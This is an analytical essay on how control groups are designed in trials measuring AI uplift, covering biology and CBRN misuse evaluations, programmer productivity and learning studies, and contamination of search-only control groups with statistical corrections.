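Low success rates explain part of the difference. Controls did badly in both studies, getting about 5% of the written problems right and completing the core laboratory tasks 6.6% of the time. A low control score leaves room for improvement, so it hides an effect only when the people with AI also remain near zero. This happened on Active Site's main outcome and on one of Zhang and colleagues' coding problems, where both groups scored zero.

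Active Site's main outcome was especially hard to achieve because it required success at three tasks. If LLMs raised the success rate on each task by a quarter, about the increase seen in cell culture, and these gains multiplied, the share of participants completing all three would nearly double, from 6.6% to 12.9%. By the standard sample-size formula, detecting that change would take about 345 people per arm, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

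The two studies also differ in how many outcomes they analyze per person. Active Site's main analysis has one outcome per person, so its uncertainty reflects how much novices vary. Most of the answers in Zhang and colleagues' study came from the same ten people, so the data describe those ten in fairly good detail but are less informative about anyone else.

The results are therefore compatible. LLMs available in mid-2025 could greatly improve a novice's answers to difficult biology questions but have a smaller effect, or none, on the novice's ability to do the work.

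### Choosing a task of the right difficulty

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial than Active Site's, run at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience were asked to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet alone, and five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person succeeded in the internet-only group and three succeeded in the o1 group. With groups this small, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about half the time.

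The researchers judged the task too easy for measuring uplift because the control group could mostly complete it. The researchers had also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. Anthropic had a similar problem in a 2024 pilot with eight people. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for AI to help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no controls can complete. This avoids a ceiling effect, but Active Site's main outcome met the same standard and was too hard to reveal a modest benefit. Researchers need a task that controls rarely complete and people with AI complete fairly often, and such a task is hard to identify in advance. Recording intermediate steps lets researchers detect progress even when few people finish.

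The Los Alamos researchers also suggest making a task harder with tight deadlines or with mislabelled samples that the control group might struggle to diagnose. This is reasonable if a real attacker would face the same obstacles. Otherwise it puts the control group at an artificial disadvantage, since researchers would be choosing difficulties they expect AI to relieve.

### Starting with AI or revising with it

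Amazon tested the use of an AI model it had not yet released, both before people had an attack plan and after they had made one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 527 non-experts who wrote hypothetical plans for attacks in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

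Each domain had three groups, most with about 45 people.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover group | Wrote a plan with internet search | Revised it with the model |
| Control-only group | Wrote a plan with internet search | Did not take part |
| Treatment-only group | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Gupta and colleagues estimated "generative" uplift by comparing plans written with the model on the first day to all the plans written using search. They estimated "revisionist" uplift by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans to its first-day plans. A domain met their criterion if the same measure of quality improved in both comparisons, and each improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale.

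Only the radiological domain met the study's criteria. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its content filters, and reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds. Amazon was testing its own product, but it had set the criteria beforehand, which limited how far it could adjust them to suit the results.

The second-day comparison has a serious gap, because no group revised its plans with search alone. The first session lasted six hours and the second added four, so people might have improved their plans because they had more time or returned to them after a break. Gupta and colleagues' revisionist uplift combines those effects with the effect of the model.

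The study could have separated the effect of the model from the effect of extra time to revise by bringing back some of the control-only group for four more hours of search. Suppose plans improved by 8 points when people revised with the model and by 5 when they revised with search. The model's contribution would then be 3 points, but comparing the crossover group's revised plans only with its earlier ones would put it at 8.

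The radiological result doesn't depend on revision alone, because it also had to hold in the first-day comparison, when both sides had six hours. The gap matters more for the chemical domain, where the model brought no scientific gain but the plans' operational side, such as avoiding detection, improved on revision. Extra time could explain some or all of that improvement.

The first-day comparison is also unclear. Gupta and colleagues write that people without the model had a search engine "instead", which leaves open whether people with the model could also search. If they couldn't, the comparison measured the effect of replacing search with the model rather than adding the model to search. An attacker would have both, so the comparison could then understate how much the model would help an attacker.

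Failing to meet the criterion doesn't show that the model added nothing. With 45 plans in one group and 90 in the other, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and Gupta and colleagues' correction for testing many measures means the difference must be even larger.

The study also shows that an impressive answer is not enough to establish marginal risk. Experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans made with the model's help reached expert-level quality of instruction, almost the same share as in the radiological domain, yet the chemical domain did not meet the criterion for uplift. A company that looked only at the quality of the model's output would have treated the two domains alike.

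### Written plans from 2023 to 2026

Earlier trials of AI-assisted planning found little benefit from adding AI to internet access. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and an LLM available in the summer of 2023. The viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64).

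OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students for *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 and the internet scored 0.88 points higher than experts with the internet alone, and students scored 0.25 points higher. These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.8 standard deviations or more, so it was not strong evidence that GPT-4 was harmless.

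Anthropic reported a different result in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Those with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made fewer critical mistakes than those with the internet alone. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, but each condition had only eight to ten people.

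Anthropic contrasts this with the 2023 experiment and points out that models had improved substantially since then. That probably explains part of the gap between the results. But the trials also had different participants, scoring and safeguards, so the gap doesn't measure progress in AI.

Trials with 2026 models have also been small. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, again without safeguards. Biologists with PhD-level training had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders counted the critical failures in each protocol, out of a possible 18. Any one of these errors would ruin the procedure.

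| | Participants or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than an internet-only group, but the internet-only group had just six members. Nobody produced a complete protocol. The comparison between models is even less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, but this may be due to chance, or because the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

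In Anthropic's trial, as in Zhang and colleagues' study, the model did about as well alone as with a person. If that pattern holds, the effect of adding the model to internet access could be larger for a less skilled user than for these biologists, since the user would contribute less and the model would still supply most of the protocol. The trial can't confirm this, because all its participants were trained biologists.

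In a second exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. Anthropic describes no control group. Expert graders could judge whether the plans were workable and how much the model seemed to have contributed, but with no internet-only group for comparison, they couldn't measure how much the model improved the plans.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that teams of general biologists had outperformed teams of plant-disease specialists in an exercise with its next major model, Claude Mythos 5. The company took this as a sign that the model might substitute for specialist knowledge. The result is suggestive, but the exercise compared two kinds of team, so it can't show how much worse either would have done without AI.

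Sample sizes may not have grown since. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on chemical and biological risk for a later model, agrees with the company's main conclusion but warns that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Cost may be one reason, since Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. The METR author considers staff and time greater obstacles. The trial took four people more than a year to set up, and AI companies released four leading models while it ran.

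### Doctors with GPT-4

The same design suits studies of beneficial uses in which people keep their existing tools. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors in the United States an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use GPT-4.

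Doctors with GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it does not rule out a useful one.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone on the cases, using a carefully written prompt. It scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources, with an interval from 2 to 30. Doctors in the GPT-4 group had access to a model that could outperform them, so lack of information was apparently not the main obstacle. They may have asked narrower questions than the researchers did, or kept their own diagnosis when the model disagreed.

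The doctors' scores are more relevant to a hospital than GPT-4's own score, because the hospital would be adding GPT-4 to the references its staff already use. The doctors' scores suggest that buying access may not be enough to improve diagnosis. Given GPT-4's own score, training doctors to use it might be worth testing in a trial where both groups have the model and only one gets the training.

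## Documentation, forums and search in studies of programmers

Outside exams, programmers rarely work without assistance. Before LLMs, they read documentation, pasted error messages into Google, and copied code from Stack Overflow. A trial that took all of this away from the control group would compare AI assistance with a way of working that almost nobody uses. Researchers therefore usually let the control group keep some of these resources, and the results depend on which ones.

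The code editor is one of those resources. Ordinary autocompletion suggests names that already exist in the program, so if a programmer has defined a function called "add_two_numbers", they can type a few letters and the editor will finish the name. An LLM-based tool such as Copilot can also write the function's body. A researcher who bans "autocomplete" therefore needs to specify which kind.

Forums are a more complicated resource because programmers can post new questions as well as read old answers. Posting would make little difference in a half-hour task, since a reply may not arrive in time, but it could matter a lot in a project lasting weeks. A trial that lets controls post partly compares AI with human advisers, who may themselves have asked a chatbot. Active Site's biology trial didn't allow controls to post.

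### Forums, manuals and books compared

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) tested some of these resources separately. They recruited 54 people who could program for Android, most of them students, and assigned them in rotation to four groups. One group could use only the official Android documentation, a second only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books. The fourth, the free-choice group, could use the books and anything on the web.

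All participants worked on four tasks for the same app, such as storing a user's password on the phone, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions, and the researchers had checked that each resource contained a secure one. They deliberately said little about security, because programmers are often focused on other things.

| | Tasks with working code | Working solutions that were secure |
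|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 67% | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Books only | 66% | 27 of 37 (73%) |
| Free choice | A little over half | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| Official documentation only | 40% | 18 of 21 (86%) |

People with Stack Overflow got significantly more code working than people with the official documentation, but significantly less of their working code was secure. The groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure. The Stack Overflow group's lead came entirely from working but insecure solutions, of which it produced 17 and the documentation group produced 3.

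The 86% figure for the documentation group may make the documentation look better than it was, because it covers only solutions that worked. Fewer people in that group got their code working, and those who did may have been better programmers. Counting secure, working solutions as a share of all tasks attempted avoids this problem, and by that measure the group using books did best.

Only one person in the free-choice group used a book, however. Everyone in that group started with Google and opened the official documentation, and all but one visited Stack Overflow. For almost all of them, documentation made up between 50% and 85% of the pages they opened, not counting Google search pages. Yet their results looked more like those of the Stack Overflow group. The researchers saw people read the documentation for a while and then paste in code from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

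A log of page visits would therefore have given the wrong idea of where the code came from. The time limit may also have affected what the search control measured, since people with a whole afternoon might have relied more on the documentation.

Participants opened 41 Stack Overflow threads relevant to their tasks. Of these, 20 contained code that was ready to paste, and in 10 of those 20 all the code was insecure. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*) found security-related code from the site in 15.4% of 1.3 million Android apps. Of the apps with such code, 97.9% contained at least one insecure piece. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples from Stack Overflow reach Google's top results and attract more clicks than secure ones.

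"Search allowed" thus covers resources with quite different effects. If people with a chatbot did exactly as well as Acar and colleagues' free-choice group, they would produce working code more often than the official documentation group but less often than the Stack Overflow group. Their working code would be secure less often than the documentation group's but more often than the Stack Overflow group's. None of the AI trials below limited a group to one of these resources, so they can't show whether a chatbot gives better help than Stack Overflow alone. Repeating the Android experiment with a chatbot group would test this directly.

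### Copilot before ChatGPT

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial of Copilot in May and June 2022, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and paid them between $20 and $160, depending on how fast they finished. They gave Copilot to 45 of the programmers, chosen at random. Both groups could use their usual sources, including Google and Stack Overflow.

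Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The comparison leaves out people who didn't finish, who made up 22% of the Copilot group and 30% of the controls.

Both groups in the 2022 Copilot trial kept their other tools, so the trial estimated what Copilot added to them. Controls working with their usual methods were also unusually unlikely to use a chatbot, because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. With the same instructions today, the control group could use ChatGPT, and the trial would measure what Copilot adds to other AI tools.

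Copilot greatly sped up one small, self-contained job. Speed was easy to measure because the web server had to pass 12 automatic tests, but the researchers did not examine the quality of the code. That omission is significant because, in the Android experiment, pasting code from Stack Overflow also produced programs that worked. The researchers came mostly from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot.

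### Experts working on their own projects

METR ran a trial with a similar control condition and got the opposite result (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on those projects, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks took an average of two hours.

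When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines and ordinary autocompletion, but not generative AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not easily explain this result. But the developers knew which condition applied, reported their own working times, and chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. The researchers looked for evidence that these features explained the slowdown and found no convincing evidence, though they could not rule it out.

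Both this trial and Peng and colleagues' trial measured the effect of adding AI to search and other ordinary tools, so the control condition is unlikely to explain why the results differ. The participants and their tasks are more likely explanations. The freelancers wrote a small program from scratch, and Becker and colleagues point out that LLMs had probably been trained on a lot of similar code. The open-source projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and their developers knew things about them that were not written down.

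For the later tasks, developers had also rated in advance how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they could do from memory than on tasks that required documentation or Google. The researchers call this moderate evidence, and they collected the ratings for only about half of the tasks. The result makes sense if one of the main benefits of AI is finding information, because someone who already knows the answer has no search time to save. The baseline for comparison therefore includes developers' own knowledge as well as the tools they are permitted to use.

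The trial also shows why researchers can't replace a control group by asking people how long a task would have taken without AI. The developers overestimated the benefit of AI, predicting that it would cut their time by 24% and still believing afterwards that it had cut it by 20%. In the Copilot trial, participants underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot had improved productivity by 35%.

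The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. It isn't evidence about beginners or programmers joining an unfamiliar project, and it doesn't apply to the much more capable tools released since. Becker and colleagues wrote at the time that more reliable AI could speed up the same developers.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied whether AI interferes with learning a new software library. The research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Fifty-two programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it.

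All participants could search the web and had instructions that explained the necessary ideas with examples. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while 4 of the 26 controls ran out of time.

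Both groups in the trial had a search engine, although Techzine's description of the controls as people who coded "by hand" suggests they had no assistance. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding AI to search, and the AI group's lower scores can't be explained by a lack of access to web pages that the controls could read.

The result is also relevant to whether AI harms learning more than other sources of ready answers do. People with AI and search learned less than people with search alone, but the controls may not have had many ready answers to copy. The researchers chose Trio partly because it was less well known than a similar library, judging by the number of Stack Overflow questions about it. Controls probably relied more on the instructions and documentation than they would have with a popular library. If they had been able to paste in finished solutions from a forum, they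 might have learned less too.

Shen and Tamkin think the controls learned by fixing their own mistakes. The typical control ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user, and the gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions. How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. The subgroups that asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while those that left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged 24% to 39%. Each subgroup had only two to seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect the people rather than their approach.

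The quality of the instructions also affected how useful AI appeared to be. In a pilot with 20 people, only 60% of controls finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group, and the AI group was significantly faster. Screen recordings showed that several controls were stuck on ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, and the difference in speed was no longer significant. The pilot was too small to give a reliable estimate, so the hints may not account for the whole change. Still, a few lines of documentation may have given the controls much of the practical help they would otherwise have needed from AI.

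### Students with ChatGPT or Google

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* tested ChatGPT as a replacement for Google without AI features. Students had 30 minutes to solve three introductory C programming problems. The researchers analysed results for 29 students who used ChatGPT and 26 who used Google.

The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems and the Google group 69%. Afterwards, students answered questions about the work without seeing their code. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%, a gap of 12 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 21. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the groups forgot at about the same rate and the difference had arisen during the session.

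The ChatGPT group spent an average of 16 minutes on the problems and the Google group spent 24, so the experiment can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's help on scores from the effect of spending less time with the material. The questions also covered details of the students' own solutions, including a request to recall a line of code. A low score therefore means students remembered less of what they had submitted, but not necessarily that they had become worse at programming.

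A few students in the control group used Google as if it were a chatbot and got few useful results. Two of them never reached the last problem. The researchers suggest that students may now rely on AI or may never have learned to search without it. If this is common, control groups that use search will perform worse than they would have ten years ago, even with an equally good search engine, and AI will look better by comparison.

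The researchers excluded those two students and two from the ChatGPT group, one who also failed to reach the last problem and one who never used ChatGPT. Excluding the two struggling students from the Google group probably raised its average score, so the 20-point gap on the problems may understate how much better students did with ChatGPT.

The four trials support different conclusions, partly because of what each group could open.

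| | People and task | Without AI | With AI | Result | Effect estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, small web server | Any usual source | Same, plus Copilot | 55.8% less time | Adding Copilot to usual methods in 2022 |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts, 246 tasks on their own projects | Usual tools except generative AI | Same, plus any AI tool | 19% more time | Adding early-2025 AI to experts' usual tools |
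| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, unfamiliar library | Web search and instructions | Same, plus GPT-4o | Quiz score of 50%, compared with 67% | Adding a chatbot to search while learning |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students, three C problems | Google without AI features | ChatGPT without search | Better code (89%, compared with 69%) but worse recall (41%, compared with 53%) | Replacing search with a chatbot |

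An employer whose staff can use both AI and the web will learn more from the experiment with Trio than from the one with C. The student experiment is more relevant to a university deciding which of the two tools to allow in a programming lab.

### Stack Overflow's decline

Few people now post questions on Stack Overflow. The site received 207,000 new questions in March 2014 and 1,442 in July 2026, or about 47 a day across all programming languages, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

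The decline began around 2014, so ChatGPT can't have started it, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. But ChatGPT seems to have changed what people asked. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions posted between 2018 and 2023. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

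This pattern suggests that programmers took routine questions to the chatbot and kept asking people the unusual ones. The pattern can't have lasted in that form, because by July 2026 the site was receiving fewer questions in total than the earlier increase had added.

Poleg cautions in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that these figures count new questions on one site, not all the ways programmers look for information. They also don't show how many people still read the old answers. A control group can use millions of existing threads even if no one adds to them, so a read-only forum control remains workable for established languages and libraries.

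A forum control will work less well for anything new. A library released in 2026 may have hardly any threads, and advice about older software goes out of date. A chatbot's results could therefore improve relative to a forum control's from one year to the next without the chatbot getting any better. Letting controls post questions might not solve this, because the experts who used to answer may have left, although each question could also get more attention now that there are so few. The monthly counts don't show which has happened.

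Most respondents to a survey in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), including many experienced developers, already used AI to learn about new technologies. Shen and Tamkin recruited only people who had tried AI coding assistants, so their control group had to work without a tool they knew. By 2026, METR had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI.

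A control group limited to forums, documentation and search no longer represents how most programmers work. It can still be used to measure the overall effect of AI, meaning what AI adds to the resources programmers had before LLMs. But a company whose programmers already use a chatbot needs a control group that keeps the chatbot when it is deciding whether to buy a new coding assistant.

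## Keeping AI out of the search group

A search control measures what people can do without AI only if they don't use it. Contamination, meaning AI use by people whose control condition forbids it, can be deliberate or accidental. Participants may open a chatbot, which takes a few seconds on any phone. They may also come across AI output without looking for it, in AI summaries above the search results and on web pages written with an LLM.

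The second route is hard to avoid on an ordinary search engine. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found that Google produced an AI summary for about two in five everyday searches made by people in the United States over two weeks. If each search independently had that chance of producing a summary, someone who made five searches would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

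In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that AI search features and AI-written pages both make a control group less "clean". They note that researchers sometimes try to get around this by defining the control condition as "2023 level online resources", but search results still include pages written since then. They suggest keeping the control group off certain search engines or websites. None of the trials below had a general way to filter out AI-written pages.

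### Instructions and incentives

The easiest safeguard is to tell people not to use AI. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, using an attached report. The treatment group had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the control group had no assistance. The researchers told everyone twice not to consult outside sources, and a pop-up repeated the rule to anyone who left the page. Even so, 31% of the control group left the page during the task.

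A search control would be harder to police, because its members have permission to leave the page.

Participants also had a financial reason to cheat. The task took about 20 minutes, and the best answers earned a gift card worth more than 15 hours' pay at the minimum wage. McCaslin and colleagues warn that bonuses can tempt people to break the rules, but recommend them in studies of misuse because real attackers may be highly motivated.

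In Zhang and colleagues' study of biology questions, most of the people who answered the written questions were staff working in person for an hourly wage with no bonus. The researchers argue that, because they were paid this way, these staff had little or no incentive to cheat. But they also had no financial incentive to keep searching when the first few pages turned up nothing. Removing bonuses can therefore reduce cheating but also make the controls search less thoroughly.

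Some participants break the rules by accident. They may agree not to use "AI tools" without realizing that the AI-generated summary at the top of a Google results page counts.

### Blocking AI

Zhang and colleagues told their controls to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The summary comes back whenever a participant forgets to choose that tab. Mittal and colleagues asked their Google group to add "-ai" to every query, which participants can also forget. A browser extension can remove summaries automatically, but it does nothing in another browser or on the participant's phone. All three methods remove only the summaries, so participants can still open a chatbot or click on an AI-written page.

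In Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, participants worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every LLM tool the researchers knew of, including AI summaries. The two arms worked in separate spaces. The researchers also blocked email and messaging, so participants could not use them to ask a friend with a chatbot for help.

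A blocklist covers only known tools, and it needs updating because websites can add AI features, such as chatbots, after a trial is planned but before it starts. The researchers' list of LLM tools included Reddit Answers, which is part of Reddit, a discussion site that controls were allowed to read.

Supervision also ends when people go home. Active Site banned studying at home and told the controls not to use LLMs for help, but it couldn't enforce either rule on people's own devices. McCaslin and colleagues mention after-hours LLM use as a particular risk. They also warn that participants who know each other may share information, so a control could get a chatbot's advice second-hand.

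In Zhang and colleagues' study, the people answering the written questions alternated between working with and without LLMs, so anything a chatbot taught them about virology on one question could have helped them on a later question they answered without one. A firewall can't prevent this kind of leak. Assigning each person to a single condition would, but it would require many more participants.

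### Detecting AI use

Logs show what happened on the study's own equipment. Active Site installed software that recorded which applications and websites people used. Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the LLMs on their platform, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of other LLMs elsewhere.

Cruces and colleagues saved a copy of each answer every minute, then checked the answers of controls who had left the page. About 6% of all controls had direct signs of AI use in their answers, such as emojis, bullet points or fragments of a conversation with a chatbot. Another 7% had a sudden jump in word count as large as the jumps when treated participants used the assistant. The researchers therefore estimated that 13% of controls had broken the rule.

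This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Someone who drafted a reply in a word processor and pasted it in would look like a chatbot user. The researchers would have missed anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it out, because that person would not have left the page.

Researchers can also ask controls whether they used AI. In the Active Site trial, they asked at the end of the study or when a participant withdrew. Of the 76 controls, 65 said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. So 4 of 76, or about 5%, reported some AI use.

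People are more likely to be honest if they won't be penalized for their answer, which is the idea behind an amnesty question. Agarwal and Sen paid participants their bonuses before asking whether they had followed the rules, and told them that their answers wouldn't affect their pay. Some people may still lie, and nobody can report AI use they didn't notice. Active Site's question gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot as examples, so a control participant who had read an AI-written web page could truthfully have answered "never".

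The 5% and 13% figures are not a fair test of the two trials' safeguards, because Active Site relied on people to admit using AI, while Cruces and colleagues looked for people who might not have admitted it. Active Site's blocking probably still prevented a lot of AI use.

### How contamination dilutes an effect

Suppose that using AI raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 60%, an effect of 10 percentage points. In the AI arm 81% of people use it, and in the control arm 11% do. These are the rates that Cruces and colleagues estimated for their less educated participants. The AI arm will succeed 50 + 0.81 × 10 = 58.1% of the time, and the control arm 50 + 0.11 × 10 = 51.1%. The researchers will observe a difference of 7 points instead of 10. In general:

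observed effect = effect of use × difference in AI use between the arms

7 = 10 × 0.70

The table shows what happens as more of the control arm uses AI. The last column gives the approximate sample needed to detect the effect, as a multiple of the sample needed with perfect compliance. It rises quickly because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

| AI use in AI arm | AI use in control arm | Difference | Observed effect | Sample needed |
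|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 points | 10 points | 1× |
| 81% | 11% | 70 points | 7 points | 2× |
| 81% | 41% | 40 points | 4 points | 6× |
| 81% | 61% | 20 points | 2 points | 25× |

In the second row, the difference in AI use between the two arms is 30 percentage points short of 100. Controls who cheated account for only 11 of those points, and people in the AI arm who never used the AI account for the other 19. Researchers who worry about contamination should therefore also check that people in the AI arm are using the AI.

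Dividing the effect of access by the difference in AI use between the groups gives an estimate of the effect of use. In Cruces and colleagues' study, access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among the more educated. The differences in AI use were 70 and 71 percentage points, so the effects of using AI would be about 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. The researchers mention that random assignment makes such an estimate possible, but they focus on the effect of access.

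The calculation assumes that the estimates of AI use are right and that assignment affects scores only by changing whether people use AI. The second assumption would be false if controls became discouraged when they learned they wouldn't get the assistant. The calculation also assumes that AI use is all or nothing and has the same average benefit in both arms. If the benefit varies from person to person, dividing the observed effect by the difference in use gives the average benefit for people who use AI when assigned to it and otherwise don't, provided that nobody would use AI if told not to but avoid it if assigned to it.

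AI summaries in search results probably help less than a full conversation with a chatbot, so they don't fit the assumption that each participant gets either all of the chatbot's benefit or none of it. If everyone in the control arm gets a quarter of the benefit from summaries, and everyone in the AI arm uses the chatbot, a true effect of 10 points will appear as 7.5.

The assumption also fails when controls secretly use a better chatbot than the one in the study. Suppose everyone in the AI arm uses the study's chatbot and gains 10 points, while 30% of controls use a newer one at home and gain 40 points, and the other controls gain nothing. The control arm then gains 12 points on average, and a useful chatbot appears to lower performance by 2 points. This could easily happen in a trial that takes months or tests an older model.

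### Why dilution matters for safety

When the simple formula holds, contamination moves the measured effect towards zero, whether AI helps or harms. A chatbot that lowered students' test scores by 10 points would appear to lower them by 7. In a trial of misuse risk, the same error could make a dangerous model look harmless.

The problem is worse when results are judged against a threshold. Gupta and colleagues' criterion for the Amazon model required, among other things, an improvement of at least 10% of the scale. If AI use differed between the groups by only 70 percentage points, a true improvement of 12% would appear as 8.4% and miss the threshold. A company could release the model with weaker safeguards because some people in the search group had used AI against the rules.

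However, contamination is a poor explanation for Active Site's main result. All but two of the 77 people in its LLM arm used the LLMs at least once. Even if all seven controls who didn't answer the question had used AI, the share of people using it would differ by about 83 percentage points between the arms, and the measured effect would be only a sixth smaller than the true one. Correcting for this would raise the largest benefit within the 95% confidence interval from about 7 percentage points to 8. The correction counts one use of a chatbot in eight weeks the same as daily use, so it probably overstates the dilution from reported use. Controls who used AI and denied it could have diluted the effect further.

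### Why not remove the people who cheated?

Dropping control participants who used AI and comparing the rest with the AI arm can undo the benefit of random assignment, as exclusions probably did in the first fraction experiment.

Suppose that 20% of participants find a task hard and succeed 20% of the time unaided, while the other 80% succeed 60% of the time. The unaided average is 52%. AI raises both groups' success rates by 10 points, so the AI arm averages 62%. In the control arm, everyone who finds the task hard uses AI against the rules, which raises that arm's average to 54% and reduces the observed effect to 8 points. If the researchers exclude those who used AI from the control arm, the remaining controls average 60%, and the effect appears to be only 2 points because the people who find the task hard are now counted only in the AI arm.

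Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem because it keeps participants who cheated in the control arm. In the example, it gives an estimate of 8 points, which is too low but much closer to the true effect of 10. Removing cheaters from the control arm could also bias the estimate in the other direction, because they aren't always the weakest participants. Cruces and colleagues estimated that 15% of their more educated control participants broke the rule, compared with 11% of the less educated.

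Active Site's main analysis kept all 153 people. As a check, the researchers then excluded the four controls who had reported using AI, and none of their conclusions changed. This order is sensible because it tests whether a few known cases matter without making the main result depend on who reported using AI.

An intention-to-treat estimate suits an employer deciding whether to buy a chatbot for its staff, some of whom will ignore it. A company assessing misuse is more concerned with an attacker who will certainly use the model, so it also needs an estimate of the effect of using it.

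### Hiding Google's AI summaries

In a field experiment, Agarwal and Sen measured how much removing AI summaries changes the way people search. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the United States installed a Chrome extension and kept it for up to two weeks while browsing normally. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group saw Google as usual. For the second, the extension hid the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The third went to Google's AI Mode, a conversational interface, whenever they searched.

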